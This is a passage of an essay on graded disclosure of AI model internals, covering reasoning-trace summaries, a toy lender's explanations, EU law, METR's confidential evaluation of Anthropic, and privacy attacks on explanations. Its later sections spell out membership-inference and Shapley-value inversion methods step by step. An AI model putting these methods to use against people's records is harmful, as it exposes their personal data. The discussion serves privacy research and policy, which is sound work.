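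Hall and colleagues give the example of anonymised data. In the 2000s, companies published large datasets with the names removed, assuming that nobody could identify the people in them. Researchers used data released by AOL and Netflix to show that this assumption was wrong. Organisations became more careful as a result, and other researchers developed more rigorous privacy protections. If the first researchers had kept their methods secret, companies might have published such data for longer.

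Some critics see AI companies repeating early mistakes in security. The terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage tests that would reveal flaws, and some developers have told researchers to remove parts of their findings. This is a strong objection to relying on secrecy as a defence against attackers, especially when a company uses secrecy to keep outside testers away.

The analogy works much less well for copying. A cipher's key is separate from its design, so its owner can publish the design and lose nothing as long as the key stays secret. A language model's weights determine how it works and are also what the company wants to protect, so publishing them to improve security would mean giving the product away. Flaws are also harder to correct. A software company can send its customers a corrected version, but people who have downloaded a model's weights can keep using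 the flawed one.

Hall and colleagues acknowledge other differences. A model's behaviour depends on its training data, which may be private, and even part of a model's weights can expose some of that data. Publishing the measures a model optimises can also make them easier to game, and they find no good equivalent of this problem in security. They also stress that openness in security never meant publishing every detail, and that people in the field generally prefer to reveal flaws in stages.

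The longer version of *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* cites the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that publishing a program's code makes it safer only if people study the code and its developers fix faults promptly. Releasing billions of weights without tools for interpreting them may bring few of these security benefits, although someone copying the model could use the weights immediately.

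### What outsiders can't check

Hiding internals may protect a company's investment, but it also puts users at a disadvantage. When a chatbot shows only a summary of its reasoning, the user cannot tell whether something important is missing. A short summary has to leave out most of the reasoning, and the company decides what the summariser should keep. Suppose the full reasoning includes the sentence "this user probably can't afford a direct flight", but the summary mentions only a comparison of routes. The summary is accurate, but it doesn't tell the user why she was not offered a direct flight.

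*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, an essay from June 2025, argues that withholding full reasoning traces harms businesses and researchers as well as ordinary users. Lawyers, doctors and programmers increasingly rely on these models, but outsiders have few ways to test how closely a summary follows the full trace. Researchers also need full traces to test whether the traces themselves are reliable, for instance whether signs of trouble in the reasoning predict a bad answer. If only the developer can run such tests, everyone else has to trust its account of the results.

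The essay described Anthropic as the most open of the leading companies at the time because it showed Claude's full reasoning. Since then, Anthropic's policy has moved closer to OpenAI's, and its guide describes summaries as keeping the full benefit of the model's thinking. That may well be true of answer quality, which hiding the trace does not change, but someone who wants to check how the model reached an answer does not get the full benefit from a summary.

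The risk of distillation does not justify all of this secrecy. Distilling a model takes thousands of traces, and preferably millions, but an examiner could learn a great deal about whether summaries are accurate from a few hundred. A company could let the examiner compare those traces with their summaries on its own premises, so that competitors would get nothing to train on.

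## The case for grading disclosure by interest and audience

Supporters of graded disclosure would give each recipient the detail they need for their purpose and require anyone who receives sensitive detail to keep it confidential. An examiner's confidential access to reasoning traces would be one of several levels of disclosure.

Without a rule for choosing the grades, a company could describe any amount of secrecy as graded disclosure. Courts face a similar problem when they review a measure that limits someone's rights, and many of them ask whether it is proportionate to its purpose. Adapted to disclosure, their reasoning gives three tests:

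- Interest: what does the recipient want to know, and how much depends on it?
- Necessity: would a less revealing disclosure serve her as well?
- Leakage: is the benefit that only the fuller disclosure can provide worth the extra leakage it causes?

The leakage test compares a disclosure with the next less revealing one, not with no disclosure at all. For example, a lender can publish the list of inputs to its formula without publishing the formula, and that list might provide most of the benefit.

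### What the refused applicant should receive

The toy lender has at least four options when it writes to the applicant.

| What the lender tells her | What she can do with it | What a copier learns |
|---|---|---|
| That it refused her | Apply elsewhere | One combination of facts that fails |
| The data it used | Also correct a mistake, or object to the use of her address | The list of inputs |
| The data, with a realistic change to each entry that would have got her the loan | Also plan a new application | Rough weights |
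| The formula and the pass mark | Also work out any combination of changes | Everything |

Her interest is strong, since she has lost a loan and can't find out why by herself. A person's interest can be strong even when little money is in dispute. The contract in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* cost only 10 euros a month, but the same faulty credit assessment could have hurt the customer again with the next company.

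The necessity test rules out a refusal without explanation, which gives her nothing to correct or contest. It also favours realistic changes over exact ones. She can achieve "no missed payments" by getting a wrong record corrected, but she cannot achieve "two-thirds of a missed payment fewer". The realistic change also reveals less to someone trying to copy the model.

She could still learn something from the formula that she can't learn from the three separate changes. Suppose she expects a pay rise of 500 euros a month and plans to stay at her address for another year. Her score would be 5 − 3 + 4 = 6, which is enough. But she could learn this by asking the lender about that one plan, and a yes or no reveals much less than the formula. The lender would have to limit how many plans people can ask about, since someone could work out nearly the whole rule from about 30 well-chosen answers.

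So the applicant should get the data, the realistic changes and an answer to a few questions about her own plans.

If she suspects discrimination, she also needs figures about groups and an auditor who can run the model.

### What the chatbot user should receive

A user's stake in knowing how a chatbot has profiled her depends on what the profile affects. A wrong guess about her age does little harm if it only changes restaurant suggestions, but it matters more if the company restricts the answers she gets because the model has classified her as a child.

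A few labelled readings serve a user better than either a general notice or raw activations. A notice that the model infers people's ages doesn't tell her what it inferred about her, and she can't read raw activations, though they reveal a great deal. TalkTuner's four attributes have four, two, three and three categories, so a display of them can show 72 profiles. Its labels therefore convey little more information per turn than six yes-or-no answers, compared with 5,120 numbers for each layer of the model behind it.

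A user should also be able to correct a model's guess about her and see what changes. Some people find such guesses unpleasant, so a company could reasonably show them only on request. If a guess restricts what she can do, the company should tell her without being asked, because she may never suspect that the model made one.

Showing a user the model's guesses about her can itself compromise her privacy, since anyone who shares her computer could see them. She also can't tell from the display which guesses the company left off. To find those, somebody has to search the model's activations for other attributes that change its answers. An outside examiner could do this under a duty of confidence and publish the list of attributes, which is the part of the result that users need.

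### Ways to disclose part of a model

| Form | Example | Recipients it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected readings | A chatbot shows a user her presumed age | Users | The company chooses the readings |
| Summary | A second model condenses a reasoning trace | Users | It may omit what mattered |
| Aggregate | A lender publishes its error rates for different groups | Researchers, regulators, the public | It doesn't explain any one decision |
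| Delayed release | A lender publishes a formula it no longer uses | Researchers, the public | It comes too late for many of the people it affected |
| Full access under confidentiality | An auditor inspects the model on the company's premises | Auditors, regulators, courts | Everyone else has to trust the recipient |

Delaying disclosure works well for commercial secrets that lose their value quickly, such as the formula a lender used three years ago, but badly for personal data, because a medical history can embarrass someone for the rest of her life.

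The most familiar aggregate disclosure for chatbots is the system card, a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe how it tested the model and what it found. A user can learn from it how often the model misbehaved in tests, but not whether it misbehaved in her conversation.

### What an aggregate can show

Suppose the toy lender receives 625 applications, and that somebody knows which of the applicants would repay a loan.

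| | Long-settled applicants | Recent arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 400 | 100 |
| Would repay, but the lender refuses them | 40 (10%) | 40 (40%) |
| Would not repay | 100 | 25 |
| Would not repay, and the lender refuses them | 80 (80%) | 20 (80%) |

The groups are equally creditworthy, since 80 per cent of each would repay. Yet the lender refuses good borrowers four times as often when they have recently moved, presumably because its formula counts years at an address. No refusal letter could reveal this, even if every letter were complete and true, and neither could the lender's overall rate of wrongful refusals, which is 80 out of 500, or 16 per cent.

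The figures are much less useful to an individual newcomer who is refused. Of the 60 recent arrivals whom the lender refuses, 40 would have repaid. Knowing this may encourage her to complain, but she can't tell from it whether she is one of the 40 or what she should change.

Another common aggregate is overall factor importance, which averages the size of each input's attribution over many people. It can badly mislead an individual. Suppose one applicant in 20 has missed a single payment and the rest have missed none. Missed payments then change the average score by only 3 ÷ 20 = 0.15 points, so they would come last in a published list of factors. But they took three points off the refused applicant's score in the toy example, and she would have got the loan without them.

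Error rates are also harder to obtain than they appear in the table, because the lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could estimate this by lending to a small random sample of people it would normally refuse, or by looking at how they repaid other lenders. Refusal rates need no such estimate, and here they are 24 per cent for settled applicants and 48 per cent for recent arrivals. That comparison alone can't show whether the gap comes from mistakes or from a real difference in risk. To compare groups on either measure, the lender has to record each person's group, and figures for very small groups can expose the people in them.

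### Full transparency for oversight bodies alone

In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, the philosopher de Laat (2017) concludes that only oversight bodies should get full transparency. He starts from the view that everyone should see the data, how the developer built the model, and how an organisation uses it, but narrows this after considering four objections.

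He thinks that for some systems none of the objections works. A site such as TripAdvisor ranks hotels by their guests' ratings, which are public anyway. A hotel owner who learns that cleanliness counts will clean the rooms, and anyone can understand a weighted sum of ratings. Guests' ratings measure how good a hotel is, but models that predict behaviour use inputs that are only signs of what matters, such as a credit card history used to predict whether someone will repay a loan.

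For such models, de Laat first considers privacy. Published training data would soon reach companies that trade in personal information, so he would let people inspect their own entries but let only oversight bodies inspect the whole dataset.

He then argues that publishing the model itself can do harm. People who know which signs it relies on may avoid showing them. Publication can also stigmatise groups. If an airport's model treats a religion as a sign of danger, publishing that fact encourages everyone else to suspect its members. He would therefore show such a model only to oversight bodies, unless its developers can build it to avoid the problem.

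The third objection is that companies regard their models as property. De Laat notes that open-source software firms survive without such secrecy, but he sees little chance of persuading most companies to do the same. As a compromise, he proposes letting oversight boards inspect models under a duty of secrecy, beginning with models that serve public purposes.

Finally, disclosure achieves little if even experts can't interpret a model. De Laat would prefer that developers use models people can understand, or find ways to explain the others afterwards, even if the models become less accurate. He doesn't treat the difficulty of interpreting a model as a reason for secrecy.

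Under de Laat's scheme, people affected by a decision would still get a full explanation of it, and oversight bodies would help ensure this. He regards the restrictions on the public as provisional. If developers learn to build models that are both understandable and hard to manipulate, and companies give up their property claims, the public could see the models too.

De Laat expects an individual explanation to give little help to someone who wants to exploit the model. The toy lender shows that this depends on how the explanation is worded, since three exact counterfactuals are enough to copy the lender's rule. Under his argument from stigma, an airport that hides its use of religion from the public avoids spreading prejudice, but it also keeps the people it singles out from objecting, so they would depend entirely on the oversight body to object for them.

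### Unequal errors as a reason to disclose more

Some legal scholars would disclose more to the public than de Laat would. They start from the idea that an organisation that uses a model to judge people acts partly on the public's behalf but also has its own interests. A lender may be content with a cheap formula that turns away good borrowers, because the borrowers bear most of the loss. If the lender says it must keep the formula secret to protect its investment, outsiders can't tell whether that is true or whether it is hiding poor work.

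These scholars therefore begin with facts whose publication harms no legitimate interest: how often the model is wrong, in which direction it errs, and how its decisions are distributed across groups. A competitor can't rebuild a formula from its error rate. Any further information the organisation has to disclose depends on how good the model is.

If a model is wrong very often, advocates of graded disclosure see little worth protecting and would usually require extensive disclosure. If it is seldom wrong about any group, outsiders have less reason to investigate it, and the company's claim to have a valuable secret is most believable. Models of middling quality are harder cases because an investigator may need to look inside them to find out whether the developer made a reasonable compromise or made little effort.

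Large differences between groups, or errors that run mostly in one direction, would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure. It would be up to the organisation, not the people it refused, to rebut that presumption with a good explanation. The toy lender would face the presumption on both grounds. Among settled applicants, it wrongly refuses two for every one it wrongly approves, and among recent arrivals it wrongly refuses eight for every one.

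Organisations should be able to rebut the presumption, because unequal error rates don't prove that a model is unfair. When two groups repay at different rates, a score that means the same level of risk in both will usually produce unequal error rates. The toy lender can't use this defence, because its two groups repay at the same rate.

The scholars suggest several ways to disclose more without publishing everything. Disclosure can be:

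- staged, so that a lender first reveals its data sources and the aims of its model, and reveals finer detail only if the earlier disclosures suggest a problem;
- partial, as when it publishes a general description, statistics about the training data, or its code with the sensitive parts removed;
- mediated, so that an auditor, an agency or a judge examines the model and reports the result;
- specific to an audience, as when researchers sign confidentiality agreements and may run only certain tests.

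A lender might reply that it doesn't know its error rates. The scholars would fault the lender for that, because an organisation that uses a model for important decisions ought to know how often the model is wrong. If lenders had to publish the rates, they would also have to collect figures that many may not have today.

This is a better answer than de Laat's to the worry that oversight happens entirely in private, since anyone can read an error rate and ask questions. But a lender that reported its errors only by sex and age might look fair while it turned away recent arrivals. Someone other than the lender would have to choose the groups and decide how large a gap in error rates should trigger the presumption.

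### Graded duties in European and American law

The EU's AI Act already grades disclosure by audience. Affected people get an explanation under Article 86. Authorities can get much more, because developers of high-risk systems must prepare technical documentation and hand it over on request. The authorities must protect the trade secrets in it.

The postponement of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 also covers these documentation duties, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The National Law Review reports that the amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were originally due to start. Systems built into products that already have their own safety rules have until 2 August 2028. Someone refused a loan will probably have to rely on the GDPR until the end of 2027.

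De Laat mentions a 2003 US federal law that requires credit bureaus, the companies that compile people's borrowing records, to give consumers who ask the key factors that lowered their credit scores. The toy applicant would learn that a missed payment had counted against her, which is enough to make her check the record. She wouldn't learn from a list of factors how much higher her income would have to be, so the list is more useful for finding mistakes than for planning another application.

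### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In a recent case of graded disclosure, a company agreed to it voluntarily. From August to October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The study concerned a company's research rather than the treatment of any one user, but it used the arrangement that supporters of confidential access recommend.

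Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable, but that some of what it knows could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and conclusions with the public.

METR's staff did about two and a half full-time jobs' worth of work at Anthropic over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and saw internal figures on test results, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, although they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

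The public got that conclusion without most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and that it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the removals and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

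METR's access did produce something that no outsider could have found. Anthropic had published a report on the risks of its models in August, and METR was able to compare the public version with a private one. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

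A reader of the public version would probably have assumed a wider safety margin. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Trusting the evaluator

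People who can't see the evidence have to trust those who can. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR doesn't deserve that trust as a check on the company. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also considers METR's staff too small, and notes that Anthropic can take back any authority it has given them.

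Gyges wrote this in September, before METR published its assessment, which partly answers the criticism. METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work, and its published conclusion was less reassuring than the company's own. That is some evidence of independent judgement, but it is only one case, and METR was still there by invitation.

Another reply is to reduce how much trust people need. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. She accepts that outsiders will have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but thinks they should be able to read the evidence and disagree, so that they don't also have to trust the evaluator's judgement on difficult scientific questions. Publication also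 helps people tell competent evaluators from ones that are too friendly to the company, and it brings in scientists who gain less from rapid progress than the companies' employees do.

Cotra admits that evaluators can't publish everything. In an earlier investigation, METR described its methods but did not share its code or the prompts it gave to AI models. The November assessment fell much further short of her standard. METR said that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations. Other scientists would need to see such evidence for themselves.

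Confidential access also creates another place secrets can leak from. In August, METR (2026) described two security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense. In the other, in May, attackers tried to reach internal data through a part of METR's system that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. A company that gave ten evaluators the same access would have to worry about the one with the weakest security.

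### Letting the company choose the grade

Anthropic, the party with the most reason to withhold information, decided what METR could publish. METR could only report that Anthropic had used this power.

A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full version of METR's report. Anthropic replied in a letter dated 4 December, Pip White's *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, wrote that the missing information could accelerate other developers and that the company would not supply it. She accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

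The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that this was no reason to withhold it from a parliamentary committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December.

Byrne's argument is another form of the necessity test. Anthropic's stated reason for withholding information is that competitors might learn something, so that reason shouldn't apply to a disclosure that doesn't reach them. The company could answer that each committee member or staffer who reads the disclosure makes a leak more likely. That risk is real, but it is smaller than the risk from publication, which is the only one White's letter discusses.

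The usual remedy is to have someone other than the company choose the grade of disclosure. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU's highest court gave that job to data protection authorities and courts. The European Commission likewise has a legal power to request access to general-purpose models without the company's invitation. An evaluator with similar backing could ask a judge or regulator to review each redaction. The company could still protect its secrets, but it would first have to persuade the judge or regulator.

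### Access for the well connected

Graded disclosure can also reward people who already have influence. A large bank that buys a model may negotiate confidential access to its internals, while a borrower refused a loan gets a form letter. An independent researcher without connections to the company that made the model may get nothing, even if she would ask better questions than the evaluators the company invited.

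The legal scholars who favour staged disclosure suggest that unions or public interest groups could represent people who lack influence. These representatives would examine a model under a duty of confidence, and should perhaps owe a legal duty of loyalty to the people they speak for. The scholars admit that any go-between may have its own interests, and would pay attention to who funds the auditors. Representatives also need to understand both the model and the field in which an organisation uses it. Few people know both lending and machine learning well, for example.

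Anthropic has so far let METR, a small nonprofit, see material that it refused to give a committee of a national parliament. This doesn't quite fit the complaint that access goes to the powerful. The company chose who got access, which is a reason to put the grades of disclosure into law.

A legal minimum would help people who have no representative. For lending, it could consist of the data behind each decision, realistic changes that would reverse it, and error rates for groups selected by someone other than the lender. Borrowers could get all of this without signing a confidentiality agreement or knowing anyone at the bank.

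## Whether disclosure exposes personal data

Even that legal minimum would put personal data into letters and published tables. The toy lender's past customers are at risk if it used their records to set its formula. The refused applicant is at risk because the explanation she receives describes her, and so are other applicants if she needs to see their data to check that the lender treated her consistently.

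A measure that protects one of these people may do nothing for another. If the lender deleted every past customer's record and calculated new weights without those records, someone who stole the refused applicant's letter would still learn about her.

### How an explanation reveals who was in the training data

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, showed how a gradient can reveal that someone's record was in the training data. Training makes a model confident about the records it learns from, so these records tend to end up far from the boundary where the answer changes. Out there a small change to the input hardly affects the output, and every number in the gradient is close to zero. Near the boundary the numbers are larger and more spread out. Shokri and colleagues measured the spread of a gradient g as

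Var(g) = Σ (g_k − μ)², where μ is the average of the numbers in g

Suppose the toy lender turns each score into a probability of approval, p = σ(score − 6), using the same sigmoid function as TalkTuner's probes. The gradient is then p(1 − p) × (2, −3, 1). Someone who scores 6 has a gradient of (0.5, −0.75, 0.25) and a spread of 0.875. For someone who scores 10, the spread is only about 0.004. An attacker using this method would guess that the second person was in the training data and the first was not.

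This guess would be worthless against the toy lender. Its formula has only three weights, so it can't fit individual customers, and people in the training data are no further from the pass mark than anyone else. A large neural network has enough weights to fit individual records, so it may do much better on its training data than on new records, which is called overfitting.

Shokri and colleagues tested the attack on records, half of them from the training data, so random guessing would be right half the time.

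| Data | Model's accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Did the gradient attack beat guessing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping habits | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas hospital stays | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| Small photographs in ten classes | 93% | 53% | No |
| Diabetes patients | 64% | 61% | No |
| Census records | 85% | 85% | No |

The attack failed without overfitting, but overfitting alone wasn't enough for it to succeed on the photographs. Gradients vary so much from one picture to the next that their spread is a poor guide to whether a picture was in the training data.

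In these experiments, attacks that combined the gradient explanation with the model's full set of probabilities worked no better than attacks using only the stronger of the two. A company that already publishes those probabilities may therefore expose few additional people by adding gradients. For a company that otherwise publishes only the model's final answer, the explanation may be the attacker's best source of information.

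Shokri and colleagues found no leak from LIME, a popular method that tries many altered versions of an input and fits a simple formula to the model's outputs. They suspected that a weakness in LIME prevented the leak. Many of the altered inputs are unlike anything in the training data, so the model's outputs for them may reveal little about how it treats real people.

Seven years later, *XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) inferred membership from LIME after all. Shokri and colleagues had looked at how spread out LIME's numbers were. *XposedMIA* instead treated the numbers as a formula for the nearby boundary and estimated each person's distance from it. It needed one explanation per person, and its best success rate across several datasets and explanation methods was 0.95. The attacker must first calibrate the attack on at least 30 or so records whose membership she already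 knows, which an insider could easily have but a stranger might not. So an explanation that resists one attack may still reveal membership to another that uses the same numbers differently.

### Distance to a counterfactual

A counterfactual directly gives the attacker a distance to the model's decision boundary, because it is a nearby point on the other side. In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022) studied an attacker who sees only one counterfactual for each person, much as a real applicant would.

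Their more successful attack compares a person's distance from a counterfactual with the distance expected if that person had not been in the training data. The attacker trains other models on similar people and measures the target's distance in each. By the measure that Wachter and colleagues preferred, the refused applicant was 0.5 from approval. If her distance in the attacker's models is between 0.2 and 0.4, then 0.5 suggests that she was in the training data, since training on her record may have pushed the boundary away from her.

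The table shows the share of people in the training data whom this attack identified when the attacker accepted false alarms for 1 per cent of people not in the data. Random guessing at the same false alarm rate would identify 1 per cent of the people in the data.

| Data | Wachter and colleagues' search | Random search | Search guided by a generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 1.58% | 0.95% | 1.34% |
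| Home-equity credit | 1.35% | 3.72% | 5.13% |
| Diabetes patients | 1.13% | 1.59% | No counterfactuals found |

Most of these figures are close to chance. Even with the highest, 5.13 per cent, how far an attacker could trust her results depends on how many of the people she tests were in the data. If she tested 1,000 members and 1,000 outsiders, she would correctly flag about 51 members and wrongly flag 10 outsiders, so most of the people she flagged would be members. If she tested 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 were members, she would flag the same 51 members but also 990 outsiders, so only about one in 20 of the people she flagged would be a member.

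The 5.13 per cent case also reversed the expected pattern, with members closer to their counterfactuals than non-members were. The search used a generative model to invent realistic people, and such models tend to produce people who resemble their training data. An attacker who expected members to be further away would have guessed wrongly, so she would first have to find out which pattern applied.

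The attack works better when each record contains more facts. On artificial data with a very large number of facts per record, Pawelczyk and colleagues' attack outperformed attacks that used the model's ordinary outputs. Counterfactuals may therefore pose a greater risk to a lender that judges people on thousands of details of their spending than to one that uses a short form.

*Explanations Leak* (Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring what a counterfactual adds, because it compares the same kind of attack with and without one. On brainwave recordings, the attacker's accuracy was 58 per cent without the counterfactual and 77 per cent with it. This is a large increase, but it comes from one dataset, and average accuracy can't show how many people an attacker could identify with confidence.

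### Why averages hide the people most exposed

Suppose an attacker tries to work out which of 1,000 people were in a model's training data, and half of them were. She correctly identifies ten who were, with certainty, and guesses the rest. About 505 of her answers will be correct, so her average accuracy is 50.5 per cent and the attack looks harmless, even though it is a complete failure of privacy for those ten people. Researchers therefore increasingly report how many people in the training data an attack identifies at a very low rate of false alarms.

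Unusual people are often the most exposed. A model can learn what typical customers have in common without memorising any of them, but it may have to memorise a customer who resembles nobody else.

Shokri and colleagues found the clearest example of personal data being exposed in explanations that show people real training records. A lender using this method might show an applicant the records of the five past customers who most influenced the result. An attacker who already has someone's record can submit it and check whether it appears among the examples. If it does, the attacker knows for certain that the record was in the training data.

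In models trained on 2,000 hospital records, this happened for 63 per cent of all patients when the explanation showed five examples. It happened for every child under ten, but each training set included only about four of them (0.2 per cent of the data), so the exact figure isn't reliable. With ten examples, the rate was 75 per cent for all patients and 95 per cent for Asian American patients.

Belonging to a minority did not always increase the risk. In the census data, the rate with five examples was 21 per cent overall, 40 per cent for people recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, 16 per cent for Black people, and 1 per cent for people under 20. Almost nobody under 20 had a high income, so their records were easy to predict and had little influence on the model. The risk seems to depend on how hard it is for the model to predict a person from everyone else's records.

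Showing training examples as explanations can also reveal the records themselves, not just whether a particular record was in the training data. Shokri and colleagues recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 training records behind a classifier of dog and fish pictures by choosing inputs that steered the explanations away from records they had already seen. The same method recovered only 4 to 5 per cent of the hospital and census records, which each contain fewer details.

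The meaning of an attack's success rate also depends on which records the attack targets. Oksuz and colleagues describe one attack that targets only the records most likely to be vulnerable. Its success rate shows that some of a company's customers are in danger, but can't be used to estimate how many.

### Explanations of the whole model

It might seem safer to explain the model in general and leave individuals out. One way is to use a global surrogate, a simple model that imitates a complicated one. For example, a lender that uses a large neural network could publish a short decision tree that reaches nearly the same results.

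Naretto and Monreale (2022) found in *Evaluating the Privacy Exposure of Interpretable Global Explainers* that publishing surrogate trees increased the risk of membership inference. Naretto, Monreale and Giannotti (2025) extended that work to explanations of single decisions in *Evaluating the Privacy Exposure of Interpretable Global and Local Explainers*. They describe the earlier result more strongly, saying that an attack on the surrogate revealed more than an attack on the original model.

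A surrogate tree can expose a person by giving him a branch of his own, even though the tree is simpler than the original model and should retain less of its training data. Suppose one branch reads "income above 9,000 euros, at least seven missed payments, less than a year at the address: refuse." If only one past customer fits this description, the branch probably exists because of him, and a neighbour who knows his history could work out that he had borrowed from this lender. Oksuz and colleagues report that the leak depends on how closely the surrogate imitates the original and how far it overfits. A lender can limit how many queries people make to its model, but once it has published the tree, anyone can study it for as long as they like.

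Averages can also reveal personal data. Shokri and colleagues note that in 2008 Homer and colleagues used pooled genetic data to determine whether a particular person's DNA was in the pool.

The toy lender could make the same mistake with a table of average attributions. Suppose it has 20 customers, one of whom has missed a single payment, and it reports that missed payments lowered scores by 0.15 points on average. A month later, one new customer has joined, nobody else's record has changed, and the average has risen to 0.29. The total has gone from 20 × 0.15 = 3 points to 21 × 0.29, or about 6. The new customer must have lost about three points, so he has missed one payment. With 20,000 customers, one more missed payment would not change the second decimal place. Published averages are therefore much safer for larger groups, and when a company rounds them and rarely updates them.

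### Recovering the applicant's data from her report

The applicant's discarded letter compared her with an imaginary person who had zero in every field. Shapley values usually compare a person with an average instead. Suppose the toy lender's average applicant earns 3,000 euros a month, has missed half a payment and has lived at the same address for four years. In a formula that only adds its inputs up, each attribution is

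attribution = weight × (her value − average value)

The refused applicant's report then reads −2 for income, −1.5 for missed payments and −1 for years at the address. It lists none of her actual data, but anyone who knows the weights and averages can turn the equation round:

her value = average value + attribution ÷ weight

| Input | Calculation | Recovered value |
|---|---|---|
| Income, in thousands of euros | 3 + (−2 ÷ 2) | 2 |
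| Missed payments | 0.5 + (−1.5 ÷ −3) | 1 |
| Years at the address | 4 + (−1 ÷ 1) | 3 |

Her score alone would not have revealed this, because many different sets of data produce a 4. Someone who earns 3,500 euros, has missed one payment and has just moved in also scores 4, for example, but only her data fits the report.

An attacker who doesn't know the weights or averages can find them by submitting two applications of her own. If an income of 4,000 euros gets an attribution of +2 and one of 5,000 euros gets +4, each extra thousand adds 2 points, so the average, where the attribution is zero, must be 3,000. If she changes all three inputs between the two applications, she learns the other weights and averages at the same time. She can then calculate any customer's inputs from the attributions in their report.

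Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, used the same two stages against explanation services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. According to Oksuz and colleagues, they first learned from their own queries how inputs relate to explanations, then used the explanations given to other people to reconstruct those people's inputs. Neural networks were generally the most vulnerable of the models they tried. The easiest inputs to recover were the ones that mattered most to a decision, which are also the ones a person most needs an explanation to mention.

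Toma and Kikuchi proved that recovery is exact when the model is a linear regression and the Shapley values are computed exactly, as in the toy example. For other models, their success varied. Real services often approximate Shapley values to save computing time, which makes recovery less precise.

To carry out any of these attacks, an attacker needs another person's report, which they might intercept, steal from storage or find after its owner has shared it. Shapley inversion is dangerous because a list of attributions looks anonymous. A company might email a chart of them or keep it in a poorly protected log, even though it would never treat the original application that way. Inversion doesn't make a full explanation letter more dangerous if the letter already states the applicant's income, because anyone who obtains the letter can read the income directly.

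Explanations of a model's results on images have a similar problem. Many are maps showing which parts of an image influenced the result. Zhao and colleagues found that such maps helped an attacker reconstruct the image, because they preserve its layout.

### Traits that the model never received

Companies often remove race or sex from a model's inputs to avoid discrimination. Duddu and Boutet tested whether explanations could still reveal such traits. According to a summary by Oksuz and colleagues, the tests covered four datasets and four kinds of model, and attackers could infer the traits better from the explanations than from the predictions alone. Some of the leak remained when neither the training data nor the inputs contained the trait.

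A report can also let readers guess personal facts that the lender never recorded. The toy lender doesn't record where applicants were born, but an attribution of −3.5 for years at the address means that the applicant moved in six months ago. If most people in the area who moved in that recently are recent migrants, anyone who reads the report can guess that this applicant is one too.

A guess about a person can harm them even if it is wrong. The risk of such guesses also complicates discrimination investigations, because investigators want to see any attribution that exposes a stand-in for race. The applicant and an auditor have good reasons to receive that attribution, but a marketing company does not.

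### When checking an explanation needs other people's data

The man whom the lender secretly penalised for his postcode could have discovered this by comparing himself with a neighbour, but he would have needed the neighbour's income, payment record and result. The court's expert in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* asked for other people's scores for a similar reason.

Removing the neighbour's name would not help much, since the man knows who lives next door.

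A loan applicant often doesn't need a real neighbour's file for comparison, because an auditor can rerun his own application with a different postcode, which exposes nobody else's data. This shows what the model does with given inputs, but not how the lender has treated people in practice, such as whether staff overrode the model for some customers. To find that out, an auditor has to see real files, but the applicant needs only the auditor's findings.

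### Text recovered from activations

A chatbot conversation can contain far more about a person than a loan application, so it matters whether a language model's activations reveal what the user typed. Many engineers assumed they didn't, because a network transforms its input many times and different texts seemed likely to produce the same activations.

In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost never produce identical activations at the last token in models of the kind behind most chatbots. For any two different prompts, the weight settings that would make these activations identical are like a line on a sheet of paper. The line has no area, so a point chosen at random has zero probability of landing on it. Developers start training from random weights, and Nikolaou and colleagues proved that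 ordinary training steps don't move the weights onto the line.

The proof assumes that the network's operations are smooth and that nobody rounds its numbers. Many companies round weights or activations to save memory, which can make two prompts produce the same activations. Such collisions seem to be rare in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues found none in billions of comparisons across six language models.

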